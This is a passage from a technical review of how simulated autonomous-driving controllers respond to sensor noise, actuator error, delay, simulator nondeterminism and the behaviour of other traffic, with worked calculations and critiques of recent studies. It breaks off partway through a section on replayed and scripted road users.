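# Robustness of Learned Driving Decisions to Environmental Noise and Nondeterminism in Simulation

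## What a learned driving controller is and where randomness enters its tests

A learned driving controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is a function that turns what a car observes into steering, throttle and braking, or into a choice of manoeuvre such as waiting or turning. It is usually a neural network. Its behaviour depends on numbers set during training rather than rules written by an engineer, so developers cannot tell from the code what the car will do in a given situation and have to test it. Most research on new driving algorithms stays in simulation because of cost and safety (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving*). This is especially true for controllers that learn by trial and error.

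A simulated car may brake in one run and collide in the next, even though both runs use the same scenario (the specified road, starting situation and sequence of events). Testers add some of this variation deliberately, because real sensors make errors and real drivers differ from one another. Some of it is an unintended effect of the simulation software. To judge whether a controller is safe, a developer has to separate these two sources of variation and find out how much each affects the controller's decisions.

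### The loop of observation and action

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error. *Exploring applications of deep reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving systems* (Talpaert, Sobh and colleagues, 2019) describes it as learning a map from situations to actions that maximises a numerical reward.

A driving simulator advances in short steps, often a tenth or a twentieth of a second. At each step there is a state: the position, speed and heading of every vehicle, the colour of the lights, the grip of the road. The controller never receives the whole state. It receives an observation, for instance the measured distances and speeds of the nearest cars, and computes an action from it, such as an acceleration of −2 m/s². The simulator applies the action, moves the other vehicles and arrives at the next state. A reward function then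 turns what has just happened into a number, positive for progress and negative for a collision. In symbols:

```
o_t     = h(s_t) + noise_t
a_t     = π(o_t)
s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t, traffic_t)
```

Here s_t is the state at step t, h is the sensing that turns that state into an observation, π is the controller, and f is the simulator's rule for updating the state, given the actions of the ego vehicle (the car that π drives) and the other road users. If r_t is the reward at step t, the goal of training is to find the π that maximizes the expected value of r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + ..., where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

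The notation simplifies in two places. Some controllers keep a memory between steps, so their actions also depend on earlier observations. And "plus noise" describes a mismeasured distance better than it describes a car that the sensors miss entirely.

Engineers call a test of this kind closed-loop, because each action changes what the controller observes next. In an open-loop test, they play recorded observations to the controller and compare its outputs with a reference. This takes fewer resources but cannot show a small early error growing into a large one. The trace of a run is its recorded sequence of observations and actions, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2 and so on. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin compare such traces element by element to find the first point where two executions of the same scenario differ.

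### Training in simulation

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give a recent example of the whole procedure in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They want to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia, and train on a map of that city with 436 km of lanes. For each episode of 20 to 40 simulated seconds, their program picks a patch of the map 200 metres square and places 32 vehicles on it at random, at least 15 metres apart. One network drives all the moving vehicles, which is called self-play. A vehicle earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches. It loses up to 1 point for a collision, multiplied by a factor that grows with its speed, and a little for each step of harsh acceleration.

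The learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It collects a batch of experience, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, limits how much the controller can change in one update, and repeats with a new batch. Sisask and colleagues train their two networks for eight to ten days on a single graphics processor, one on 57 years of simulated driving and the other on 630 years.

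At the start of training, the behaviour is random and the vehicles crash constantly. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, use a simpler reward (plus 1 for reaching the goal, minus 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road). After about a day of training, their vehicles reach the goal 99.8% of the time in unseen scenarios. These controllers are meant to act as simulated road users for testing other cars, not to drive real ones. Their success was measured in the simulator in which they learned, so it is little evidence of how well they handle noise.

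Training is partly random. The network's initial weights, its training episodes and the actions it tries all come from random number generators, so running the same code with a different seed (the number that fixes a generator's sequence) produces a different controller. A result for one trained controller may not hold for another trained with the same code.

A trained controller can be deterministic, always giving the same action for the same observation, or it can compute a probability for each possible action and sample one. The network of Cornelisse and colleagues samples from 91 combinations of 7 accelerations and 13 steering angles. Sampling helps during training because the controller has to try different actions to learn from them. In a test, repeated sampling can turn a small chance of error into a large one. For example, a controller that decides ten times a second whether to pull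 out of a junction, and cannot take the decision back, might give "go" a probability of only 2% while the gap is too short. Over three seconds it samples thirty times, and the chance of at least one "go" is 1 − 0.98³⁰, about 45%. Testers can switch sampling off and always take the most probable action, but then they are testing a slightly different controller from the one that learned.

### Controllers of other kinds

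Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of a good driver to produce the driver's action in each recorded situation. It uses no reward, and Talpaert and colleagues describe it as supervised learning over pairs of states and actions. Its known weakness is that the recordings must cover the situations the car will meet. A careful driver rarely drifts half out of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. A controller trained by reinforcement learning makes its own mistakes during training and has to keep driving after some of them.

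Reinforcement learning may instead produce controllers that behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people, as *SPACeR* (2025) warns, because the reward they maximise does not require them to drive as people do. Many researchers therefore combine the methods. *TerraZero* (2026) describes one such system, HR-PPO, which uses reinforcement learning by self-play with a penalty for departing from recorded human driving.

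Hand-written control involves no learning. In model predictive control, a standard example, a program uses a physical model of the car to predict the next few seconds, picks the best sequence of commands, carries out the first command and repeats the calculation. Engineers can inspect the rule, and there is no training run that could introduce variation.

This difference affects how to interpret the evidence, because much of the best testing work uses controllers that were not trained by reinforcement learning. Osikowicz and colleagues, for example, test an imitation-learned controller in one simulator and a PPO-trained one in another. A fault in the simulator's program disturbs the car whatever controller is driving it, so findings about such faults should extend to reinforcement learning, though the size of the effect on outcomes may differ. Findings about how strongly a controller reacts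 to a wrong measurement extend less readily, because training shapes that reaction.

### The left turn

An unprotected left turn combines the sources of variation in one manoeuvre. In right-hand traffic, the ego vehicle turns left across the oncoming lane with no signal holding back the oncoming cars, so it has to give way and choose a gap. Suppose it needs 4 seconds to clear the lane from standstill, and the next oncoming car is 75 metres away, travelling at 15 m/s. That car arrives in 5 seconds, which leaves a margin of one second.

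*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trains and tests several reinforcement-learning controllers on this manoeuvre in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The controller observes its own speed and heading and the relative distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles. Its only action is an acceleration between −7.6 and 7.6 m/s². The reward is the current speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 for a collision, so driving slowly also lowers the reward.

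Randomness can enter this turn at six places outside the controller. The figures below are illustrations.

| Entry point | Place in the loop | What differs in the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | s_0 | The oncoming car begins 68 m away and arrives in 4.5 s |
| Sensors | noise_t | The controller receives 80 m where the true distance is 75 m |
| Other road users | traffic_t | The oncoming driver speeds up, or brakes to let the ego vehicle through |
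| Actuators | a_t on its way into f | The car delivers 10% less acceleration than commanded and needs 4.2 s to clear the lane |
| Timing | the step at which a_t takes effect | The command acts 0.2 s late, and the oncoming car is 3 m closer |
| Simulator program | h and f themselves | Two executions with identical inputs place the oncoming car differently |

A controller that samples adds a seventh, at a_t itself.

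None of these shifts alone uses up the one-second margin, but several together might. If a controller has learned to accept a smaller margin, a smaller total shift is enough to use it up.

Experiments usually vary some of these sources of randomness and fix the others. *Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an earlier reinforcement-learning study of the left turn, gives fifteen surrounding vehicles random positions, speeds and destinations. Fan and colleagues add a new vehicle with probability 0.5 each second. Turning drivers also break the right-of-way rule often enough that an oncoming automated car must be ready to yield (*Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, 2022).

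Sisask and colleagues vary the actuators by multiplying every steering and acceleration command by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. They also vary the road's grip. Controllers trained without the hidden factors made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a more detailed simulator in which the car responds to commands in a more complicated way. This is fairly direct evidence that a reinforcement-learned controller can come to depend on the exact response of the car it trained with. Their sensors are perfect, however, which they name as a fundamental limitation.

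### Failure probability and the two kinds of variation

Once outcomes vary, a single run cannot settle whether a controller is safe, and the natural quantity is a probability. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define a failure as any violation of the specification, that is, of a written statement of what the system should do. For the left turn the specification might be "no contact with another vehicle". Let x stand for everything the tester specifies in one run: the scenario, the starting positions, the sensor noise, the traffic. Let D be the distribution from which the tester draws x. The failure probability is then

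```
p = Pr(the run ends in a failure), with x drawn from D
```

and it belongs to the controller and D together. The same controller may fail in 1% of left turns when traffic is thin and in 8% when it is dense, and both figures would be correct. A failure rate without its distribution therefore means very little.

The variation inside D is intended, and testers control it with seeds so that they can repeat the same sensor errors and traffic. Osikowicz and colleagues give the example of a virtual laser scanner that occasionally drops weak measurement points, as a real one does. Unintended nondeterminism makes traces differ even when the scenario, the controller, the settings and all the seeds are the same. Bugs can cause it. The game engines underneath many driving simulators can also cause it when they run calculations in parallel and do not always finish them in the same order.

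Let p(x) be the chance of failure over many reruns of one fully specified x. If the simulation is deterministic, p(x) is either 0 or 1, and all the uncertainty in p comes from D. With unintended nondeterminism, p(x) can lie anywhere in between, so one rerun may pass where the last one failed. A scenario is flaky if its evaluated result differs between reruns. Osikowicz and colleagues find that more than two in five scenarios in one widely used CARLA benchmark are flaky. Traces can differ without making a scenario flaky, as when the car takes a slightly different line each time but always runs the same red light.

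### Robustness, sensitivity, repeatability and accuracy

People often say "robust" or "reliable" for four properties that can come apart.

Repeatability means getting the same result on a rerun. *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2022) measures it by the spread of vehicle and pedestrian positions over repeated runs, which is zero for a deterministic simulator. The paper defines the tolerance as the largest spread a tester can accept.

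A simulator can produce identical results on every run and still be inaccurate, meaning that its results don't match the real world. In the early experiments of Sisask and colleagues, cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible for a real car because the simulator did not limit grip. Rerunning those tests would never have exposed the mistake. Hu and colleagues list lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other road users among the differences between simulation and reality.

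Sensitivity is how much the controller's behaviour changes when something disturbs it. Whether low sensitivity is desirable depends on the disturbance. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which a vehicle on a side road, behind a stop line, meets one on the main road. When they hid the stop lines from the controller, the yielding changed in only one encounter, so the controller was insensitive to something it should have used.

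Robustness means that behaviour stays acceptable under a stated disturbance. A robust controller can still be sensitive, meaning that noise changes its actions. For example, noise might make it brake at 6 m/s² instead of 5, or wait for the next gap, without anyone being hurt.

Fan and colleagues report a case of the reverse. They tested a deterministic controller trained with an algorithm called TD3. When they added small errors to five observations from an episode, including in the direction that changes the action fastest, the TD3 controller's action changed least among the six controllers they compared with their own method. Yet when a second learned program chose the observation errors step by step, with no observed value off by more than 0.03 on the scale of the network's inputs, the TD3 controller completed 3% of its left turns and collided in 45%. Even with no disturbance, it collided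 in 22% of runs according to their results table, although they claim in the text that all three standard algorithms they tried, including TD3, had success rates above 90%.

Fan and colleagues think that the small changes in action probably come from the controller being deterministic. Determinism can hardly be the whole explanation, since a rule such as "go if the gap exceeds 5 seconds" is also deterministic and flips completely at the threshold. Five observations may also have missed the moments when the decision was close. The small changes in action are compatible with the collisions, because a controller that always applied full throttle would have a sensitivity of zero and would still hit any car in its path.

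## How noise in sensing, actuation and timing changes a decision

An error of a few metres in a measured distance may have no lasting effect, or it may send a car into a junction at the wrong moment. The result depends largely on how the error behaves over time and whether the controller can still correct the action it took. For simple controllers, a short calculation shows how both factors matter. It also helps in interpreting the experiments, most of which use only one form of error.

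### Forms of error

Observation noise is error in what the controller receives, which may be raw sensor data or a list of estimated positions and speeds. Most experiments use independent Gaussian noise, which means that at every step the program draws a new error from a bell curve centred on zero, independently of earlier errors. The standard deviation σ sets the width of the curve, and about two thirds of the errors fall within σ of zero.

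Real errors often persist. A camera that sits half a degree off its proper angle gives the same bias in every frame. A tracking program that smooths positions over the last second produces a drifting error: if it puts an oncoming car 2 metres too far away now, it will probably still do so a tenth of a second later. A common model of such correlated error is

```
n_(t+1) = ρ·n_t + √(1 − ρ²)·e_t
```

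where n_t is the error at step t, e_t is a fresh Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and as ρ approaches 1 they turn into a constant bias. The factor in front of e_t keeps the typical size of the error at σ, so a tester can change its persistence and leave its size alone.

Weather, dirt and faulty hardware degrade sensor data in different ways, so no single number can describe the damage. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) simulate eight camera faults and five faults of LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. Some faults, such as darkness, motion blur or a shift in colour, affect the whole frame. Others affect one region, such as when mud covers a patch of the lens or an obstruction blocks a wedge of the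 laser scan while the rest stays usable. Dust adds false laser returns, which make objects appear where there are none. Tao and colleagues warn that their list is not a complete model of real sensor failures.

| Disturbance | Where it enters the loop | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian error | Between the state s_t and the observation o_t | New value at every step |
| Correlated error | Same place | Drifts over several steps |
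| Constant bias | Same place | Same value for the whole run |
| Missing measurement | The sensing h itself, which leaves an object out | Lasts as long as the obstruction or fault |
| Rain, fog, darkness | h, for many objects at once | Lasts for minutes, with changes from frame to frame |
| Actuator error | Between the action a_t and the simulator's update f | Steady for weak brakes, changing for gusts of wind |
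| Delay | Before o_t reaches the controller, or before a_t reaches f | Roughly constant, with some jitter |

### One wrong "go" is enough

Suppose a controller turns left whenever it estimates that the next oncoming car is more than 5.0 seconds away. The true gap is 4.5 seconds, so it should wait. Its estimate has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The controller turns if the error exceeds +0.5 seconds, or one standard deviation, which has a probability of 0.16. A change of manoeuvre caused by a disturbance, as in this case, is called a decision flip.

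A waiting car makes this estimate many times. If it cannot turn back once it has entered the junction, a single "go" settles the matter. With ten looks and independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong "go" is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 0.82. With a constant error, all ten looks give the same answer and the chance stays at 0.16. Errors that persist for a while fall in between:

| The error changes | Independent draws in ten looks | Chance of at least one wrong "go" |
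|---|---|---|
| at every look | 10 | 0.82 |
| at every second look | 5 | 0.58 |
| once, after five looks | 2 | 0.29 |
| never | 1 | 0.16 |

The size of the error is the same in every row, so a tester who reports only σ leaves out something that can change the probability of a wrong turn by a factor of five. The same mechanism made repeated sampling dangerous in the previous section, but here the controller is deterministic and the randomness comes from the sensor.

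For simplicity, the example holds the gap at 4.5 seconds. If the car instead measures the gap every tenth of a second as the oncoming car approaches, the gap falls to 3.6 seconds by the tenth measurement. Later measurements are then much less likely to mislead, and with independent errors the chance of at least one wrong "go" is about 0.41, still two and a half times the chance from a single measurement.

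Independent errors are easy to filter. Requiring two "go" results in succession cuts the chance of a wrong "go" from 0.82 to 0.18, but delays a correct turn by one step. Averaging all ten looks reduces the standard deviation to 0.16 seconds and the chance of a wrong "go" to under 0.1%, but the car waits a second before it decides. Neither method reduces a constant bias.

Errors in the other direction are less serious. If the true gap is 5.5 seconds and an error makes the controller wait, it can reverse that decision at the next observation. Only a persistent error keeps the vehicle at the line, where it misses a gap it could have used.

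A wrong "go" does not necessarily cause a collision either. In the left-turn example from the previous section, the car needs 4 seconds to clear the lane, so a 4.5-second gap leaves a margin of 0.5 seconds. If weak acceleration increases the time needed to 4.2 seconds and the command takes effect 0.2 seconds late, the margin shrinks to 0.1 seconds.

### Why lane keeping averages errors out

Steering within a lane works differently because the controller never has to commit itself. Let x_t be the car's distance from the lane centre at step t. At each step the controller measures this distance with an error n_t and removes a fraction k of what it measured:

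```
x_(t+1) = x_t − k(x_t + n_t) = (1 − k)·x_t − k·n_t
```

If the errors are independent, the variance V of x reaches a steady state when V = (1 − k)²V + k²σ², which gives V = kσ²/(2 − k). The standard deviation of the car's position is then 0.23σ for a gentle controller with k = 0.1 and 0.58σ for a stiffer one with k = 0.5. In both cases the position varies less than the measurements do, because the controller acts on only a fraction of each error and the next error may have the opposite sign.

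Persistent errors undo this advantage:

| Form of error, all with standard deviation σ | Spread of position, k = 0.1 | Spread of position, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.23σ | 0.58σ |
| Correlated, ρ = 0.9 | 0.71σ | 0.94σ |
| Constant within a run, different between runs | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |

A constant bias shifts the car by the full bias for any k, because the controller steers until the measured distance is zero. So independent noise is the mildest case for lane keeping and the worst case for a decision the car cannot reverse. A test that uses only independent noise will tend to underestimate the risk in lane keeping and overestimate it in irreversible decisions.

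The same contrast appears after a single bad measurement. With k = 0.1, one false reading of 1 metre pushes the car 10 centimetres to the side, and less than 4 centimetres of that offset remains ten steps later. But if one false reading makes the car pull out instead of waiting, the distance between its positions in the two runs keeps growing. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², that distance is 1 metre after one second and 16 metres after four.

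Low gain reduces the effect of sensor errors, but it also makes the controller worse at resisting disturbances on the actuation side. If a side wind moves the car 1 centimetre per step, the car settles where the correction balances the wind, which is 10 centimetres off centre for k = 0.1 and 2 centimetres for k = 0.5. Reinforcement learning sets the balance between these two effects implicitly, according to the mix of sensor errors and disturbances in training. If the training simulator has neither, the reward does little to determine that balance.

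### What delay does to both

A delayed lane keeper corrects an offset that it may already have removed. With one step of delay, the spread for k = 0.5 rises from 0.58σ to 0.77σ, while for k = 0.1 it hardly changes. With three steps of delay, or 0.3 seconds if a step lasts a tenth of a second, the controller with k = 0.5 becomes unstable. It overshoots the centre by more each time, even with perfect measurements. The controller with k = 0.1 stays stable up to fifteen steps of delay.

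In the gap decision, delay biases the decision towards "go". The gap shrinks by a second every second, so an estimate that is 0.2 seconds old makes a true gap of 4.5 seconds look like 4.7. The chance of a wrong "go" on a single look rises from 0.16 to 0.27. Averaging cannot remove this bias, and averaging over past measurements adds more delay.

A trained network may behave like a fixed gain (the second formula) near the centre of a lane and like a fixed threshold (the first formula) in front of a junction. The formulas help predict which kinds of noise should worsen its decisions in each situation, but numbers for a particular network have to come from experiments.

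### Reinforcement-learned controllers under Gaussian noise

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) reports the largest jump in unsafe behaviour among the recent experiments. It uses safe reinforcement learning, in which the controller maximises its reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. A collision adds 2 to the cost, and so does leaving the road. The scenarios come from real traffic recorded in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and run in the MetaDrive simulator, where other vehicles react to the ego vehicle. The controller receives 120 distance readings, like those from a laser scanner with a range of 50 metres, along with the road edges, its own motion and ten points along its route.

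Keswani and Bhattacharyya train five algorithms in two versions each. In the second version, the controller also receives another network's forecast of how many steps remain before the next collision or road departure, up to 60 steps ahead. For the noise test, they add Gaussian errors to the laser distances and run 500 scenarios at each noise level. Without the forecast, the average cost per scenario of the controller trained with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) rises from about 2 to over 10, even at relatively low noise. With the forecast, it stays below 3 at every level tested.

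A cost of 10 means an average of five penalised events per scenario. A few very bad scenarios may account for much of it, since even without noise the plain CPO controller's cost has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 6.4. The average therefore does not show how many scenarios turned from safe to unsafe.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya attribute the improvement to steadier actions. They compare actions on 100 clean and noisy observations and find that the forecast lowers the variance by 79.7 percentage points at σ = 0.1, but by only 3.5 points at σ = 0.01. On a sensor with a range of 50 metres, these levels correspond to errors of about 5 metres and half a metre. Steadier actions can therefore explain little of the improvement at the lower noise level. The second network computes the forecast from the same observation, so the forecast adds no new measurement. It may help because a coarse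 forecast of danger changes less under noise than the individual distances, though the experiment does not isolate that effect.

Some of the benefit may come from more cautious driving. Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe the CPO controller with the forecast as conservative. Without noise, it reaches its destination in 82% of the Waymo scenarios, compared with 88% for the plain controller.

A path-following study allows a closer comparison with the lane-keeping formula. Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, train a PPO controller to follow a given path at a given speed, with no other traffic. It observes its offset, heading error, speed and steering angle, together with the curvature and target speed 5, 15 and 30 metres ahead. During one phase of training they add observation noise with σ = 0.02, on a scale where each input has been divided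 by its maximum. They then test one trained controller on an S-shaped path of 52 metres, with five noise sequences per level:

| Noise σ | Typical distance from the path (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.314 m |
| 0.01 | 0.308 m |
| 0.02 | 0.369 m |
| 0.05 | 1.549 m |
| 0.10 | 2.015 m |

In Sabaa and Emam's results, the error is 18% higher than the noise-free value at a noise level of 0.02, and five times the noise-free value at 0.05. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car typically 1.5 metres off centre has its wheels in the next lane much of the time. These figures are less favourable than the paper's description of performance as unchanged up to the training level and sharply worse only beyond 0.05.

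The lane-keeping formula predicts a spread proportional to the noise. If the extra error at 0.02 grew in proportion, the total error at 0.05 would be roughly 0.6 metres. The measured error is more than twice that, so somewhere between the two levels the controller stops damping errors as it did at lower noise. The exact point matters because Sabaa and Emam put the position error of a production satellite receiver at about 0.036 on their scale, which is in the untested range between 0.02 and 0.05.

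The scale complicates the comparison, because an error of 0.05 means 25 centimetres in position but 9 degrees in heading if the same σ applies to every input. Sabaa and Emam cite heading errors of only 1 to 3 degrees for automotive sensors, which is 0.006 to 0.017 on their scale. A realistic test would combine a larger position error with a smaller heading error, and the controller might do better in that test than the table suggests. It is also unclear from the five noise sequences whether a controller from another training run would fail at the same noise level. Sabaa and Emam trained ten controllers with different seeds, but those results are for driving without noise.

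In one racing study, noise mainly slowed the car. *Expert Knowledge-driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller to drive alone around a simulated Formula E circuit in Berlin. The training penalises turning faster than the tyres allow and sliding sideways, both signs of instability. The controller receives the track as a grid of one-metre cells around the car. With strong Gaussian noise added to its observations, the average speed falls from 43.68 to 41.20 m/s and the lap time rises from 53.75 to 57.16 seconds. The rate of sideslip violations falls from 5.22 to 3.87, and the car still completes its laps.

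Leng and colleagues attribute this to the controller becoming more conservative under noise. A simpler explanation is that small steering corrections in response to noise could slow the car without making it drive more cautiously. The study's limit on the turning rate is inversely proportional to speed, so a car that slows by 6% for any reason can turn about 6% faster before it breaks the limit. Leng and colleagues call the noise levels "moderate" and "strong" without stating their size, so nobody can compare this result with the other two.

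All three studies test controllers trained by reinforcement learning, so their results don't have to be extrapolated from another kind of controller. But racing without opponents and following a path involve hardly any irreversible choices, and none of the studies describes noise that persists from step to step, which is harder for steering to handle than independent noise.

### Evidence on actuators and computing time

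Fewer studies test actuator error directly. Sabaa and Emam come close by adding a slope of up to 3 degrees to the simulated road without giving the controllers any information about it. Gravity then adds or removes up to 0.5 m/s² of acceleration, much as a faulty accelerator or brake would. The learned controller's path error barely changes, from 0.314 metres on a flat road to 0.311 on the slope. The error of a model predictive controller, which plans with a flat-road model, rises from 0.474 to 0.524 metres. This fits the theory that a controller that keeps measuring its speed and position can correct for a steady force, even without information about its cause.

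The result is weaker when the car itself responds differently. Sabaa and Emam move the same controller, without retraining, from a simple vehicle model to one whose tyres can slip. It finishes the path with an error of 0.473 metres, which falls to 0.273 after 100,000 more training steps. When they start the car at its top speed of 8 m/s, however, both the learned and the predictive controller become unstable and end up far more than 5 metres off the path. Sisask and colleagues met a similar problem in a harder setting, where their controllers made no meaningful progress in CARLA unless training had varied the actuators. Feedback seems to cope with moderate actuator error until the car no longer responds to corrections as the controller learned it would.

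Part of the delay comes from the controller's own computation. Leng and colleagues measure about 75 milliseconds to process the observation and 1.4 milliseconds for the network to choose an action. At their average racing speed, the car covers 3.3 metres in that time, or more than three cells of its grid. The forecasting network of Keswani and Bhattacharyya takes 52 milliseconds per pass, which they regard as minimal overhead. At 15 m/s, a car travels 0.8 metres in that time.

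Hand-written control can be slower still. The first version of the predictive controller in the path-following study takes 118 milliseconds on average and 165 at worst, longer than the 100-millisecond step. A compiled version averages 16 milliseconds. The learned controller takes 0.4 milliseconds, so it may have an advantage in timing.

A simulator that pauses while the controller computes hides the effect of computation delay. Each action takes effect in the same state the controller used to compute it, so slow computation does not lower the controller's score. Leng and colleagues list sensor delay and actuator dynamics among the factors that still need testing.

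### Late detection behind an ambulance and in the rain

The errors in these tests are small changes to numbers that arrive on time, but camera systems often fail by recognising an object too late. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology study this delay in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, using a stop sign in CARLA. They run five object detectors on images from a car approaching the sign at 30 miles per hour and average the probabilities the detectors assign to the sign. The average should reach 0.75 before the car is too close to stop.

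They calculate the stopping distance from the speed s in km/h, the reaction time r in seconds and the friction f between tyre and road:

```
stopping distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)
```

With a reaction time of one second on dry asphalt (f = 0.75), this comes to just under 26 metres, and the tests use 25.55 metres. The first set of 972 scenarios combines three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 scenarios covers more extreme conditions. Fog and a low sun have the strongest effect among the weather factors.

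In one clear-weather scenario, a parked ambulance partly hides the sign. At the stopping distance the average probability is almost zero, and it passes 0.75 only when the car is less than 13.55 metres away. The detection comes at least 12 metres, or 0.9 seconds, late. With a one-second reaction time, the car would travel 13.4 of the remaining metres before it began to brake.

Detection can also be intermittent. At night in the rain, again with the ambulance, the probability climbs to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, drops to 0.55 three metres later and passes the threshold at about 12.5 metres. Behind a tree in heavy rain and fog, it briefly exceeds the threshold at 19.55 metres, falls well below it, then rises above it and stays there from around 8 metres. A controller that brakes when it receives a stop-sign detection could begin to brake, release the brake and begin again within a second. Vassilev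 and colleagues warn of this kind of premature release.

These individual cases were chosen to illustrate failure, and in a significant portion of the scenarios the detectors reached the threshold in time. However, the test is lenient in rainy scenarios because it keeps the dry stopping distance, although the same formula gives 50.7 metres on wet asphalt with f = 0.25. A detection at 30 metres would count as a success even though it came about 20 metres too late.

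The test does not include a controller. The car keeps a constant speed whatever the detectors find, so the experiment cannot show whether braking on an early, uncertain detection would have left enough time for a better one. But a controller that gets its list of objects from such detectors will receive the same late and flickering detections, whether it was trained by reinforcement learning or another method.

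### How far Gaussian noise can stand in for real sensor error

Given these detection failures, one may doubt whether the Gaussian tests mean much. When a truck hides an oncoming car, that car is missing from the list of detected vehicles, and the gap appears to extend to the next car behind it. No realistic σ produces that error. A controller that observes the six nearest vehicles would still receive six, with the hidden car left out, so its input would look normal.

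The noise in the racing study is artificial. In the controller's grid, cells on the track boundary are 1 and the others are 0. Gaussian noise might change a 1 to 0.9 or 1.2, but it doesn't move the boundary. A real measurement error would be more likely to shift the boundary by a cell or remove part of it. In the Waymo experiment, each of the 120 laser distances gets an independent error, so the errors partly cancel when a vehicle reflects several beams. Fog, however, weakens neighbouring beams together. Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that they tested only Gaussian noise and have yet to try more realistic corruption.

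Gaussian noise is most defensible as a simple screening test. It has a known size, other researchers can reproduce it, and it can reveal a collapse like the one between 0.02 and 0.05 in the path-following study. It is also a tolerable model of the error in some quantities. A satellite receiver reports positions that scatter around the true one, and a tracking program that has found a car estimates its distance with a continuous error. A controller that cannot keep its lane under independent noise of realistic size is very unlikely to keep it under persistent errors of the same size, which the lane-keeping calculation shows to be worse.

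That defence applies only to failed tests. Passing the test is little evidence that a controller can handle missing objects or small errors in an unlucky pattern, like those that defeated the TD3 controller of Fan and colleagues. Even a failed test is hard to interpret for decisions the car cannot undo, because errors that change at every step exaggerate the danger. A failure rate under Gaussian noise should therefore not be treated as an estimate of the failure rate on a real road.

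Tests with damaged camera images and LiDAR scans come closer to the real problem. Tao and colleagues test their network on the CARLA routes of the Longest6 benchmark, with faults in the camera, the LiDAR or both. The network estimates how reliable each region of the two inputs is and suppresses the damaged regions before it plans a path. Its driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, is consistently higher than that of the networks they compare it with. The driving tests use different routes and fault severities from those in training, but they draw on the same catalogue of faults. The result is therefore good evidence that a network can learn to discount the kinds of damage it was trained on, but weaker evidence that it can discount new kinds.

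Another approach adjusts the network while it drives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports closed-loop tests of five driving networks on ten routes of Bench2Drive, another set of CARLA scenarios, with severe Gaussian noise in the images. Adaptation raises the driving score of all five, but ten routes is a small sample, and where several configurations of the method were available, the results include only the one that scored highest after adaptation, which favours the method. In the accompanying comparison of planned paths, adaptation makes the paths worse in some scenarios.

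Studies without closed-loop driving are harder to use. *Safety2Drive* (2025) corrupts camera and LiDAR data in CARLA but scores only object detection under it, so it doesn't show how many missed objects would have changed the driving. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) gives a planner blank images instead of camera views in an open-loop test on recorded drives. The planner's collision rate rises from 0.09% to 1.83% with blank images, and is 0.22% with the front view alone. That it still avoids collisions in 98% of cases with no picture of the road mostly shows that the test is easy to pass, because a plausible path forward is usually free over a short stretch of recorded traffic.

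The networks in these image tests learned from recorded or labelled data, not by trial and error. The findings on how rain, mud or a blocked scanner affects an image should hold for any controller that uses similar perception. How a controller responds is less certain to carry over, because that depends on what its training required. Sisask and colleagues, for example, used perfect sensors that never dropped an oncoming car from the observation by mistake, so their controllers had no chance to learn that they might need to wait when a road looked empty.

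## How the behaviour of other road users changes the outcome

Even with perfect sensors, the ego vehicle can lose its safety margin because another driver acts differently. In the left-turn example, the ego vehicle clears the lane one second before the oncoming car arrives from 75 metres away. If the oncoming driver accelerates at 1.5 m/s² when the ego vehicle starts to turn, the car arrives after 4.1 seconds and the margin shrinks to about a seventh of a second. If the driver brakes at 2 m/s² instead, the car stops after 56 metres, before the junction.

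A simulator can control other road users by replaying recorded paths, following a script, applying a formula or running a trained network. Each method leaves out something real drivers do, so the choice of method affects the test result.

### Recorded paths and scripted events

In replay, the other vehicles repeat the paths they took in a recording, whatever the ego vehicle does. The traffic varies only if the tester picks another recording. Suppose a human drove the recorded ego vehicle at 10 m/s with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the controller under test slows to 5 m/s, the replayed car runs into it about 3 seconds later, although an attentive driver would have braked. The nuPlan benchmark limits this error by penalising only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault.

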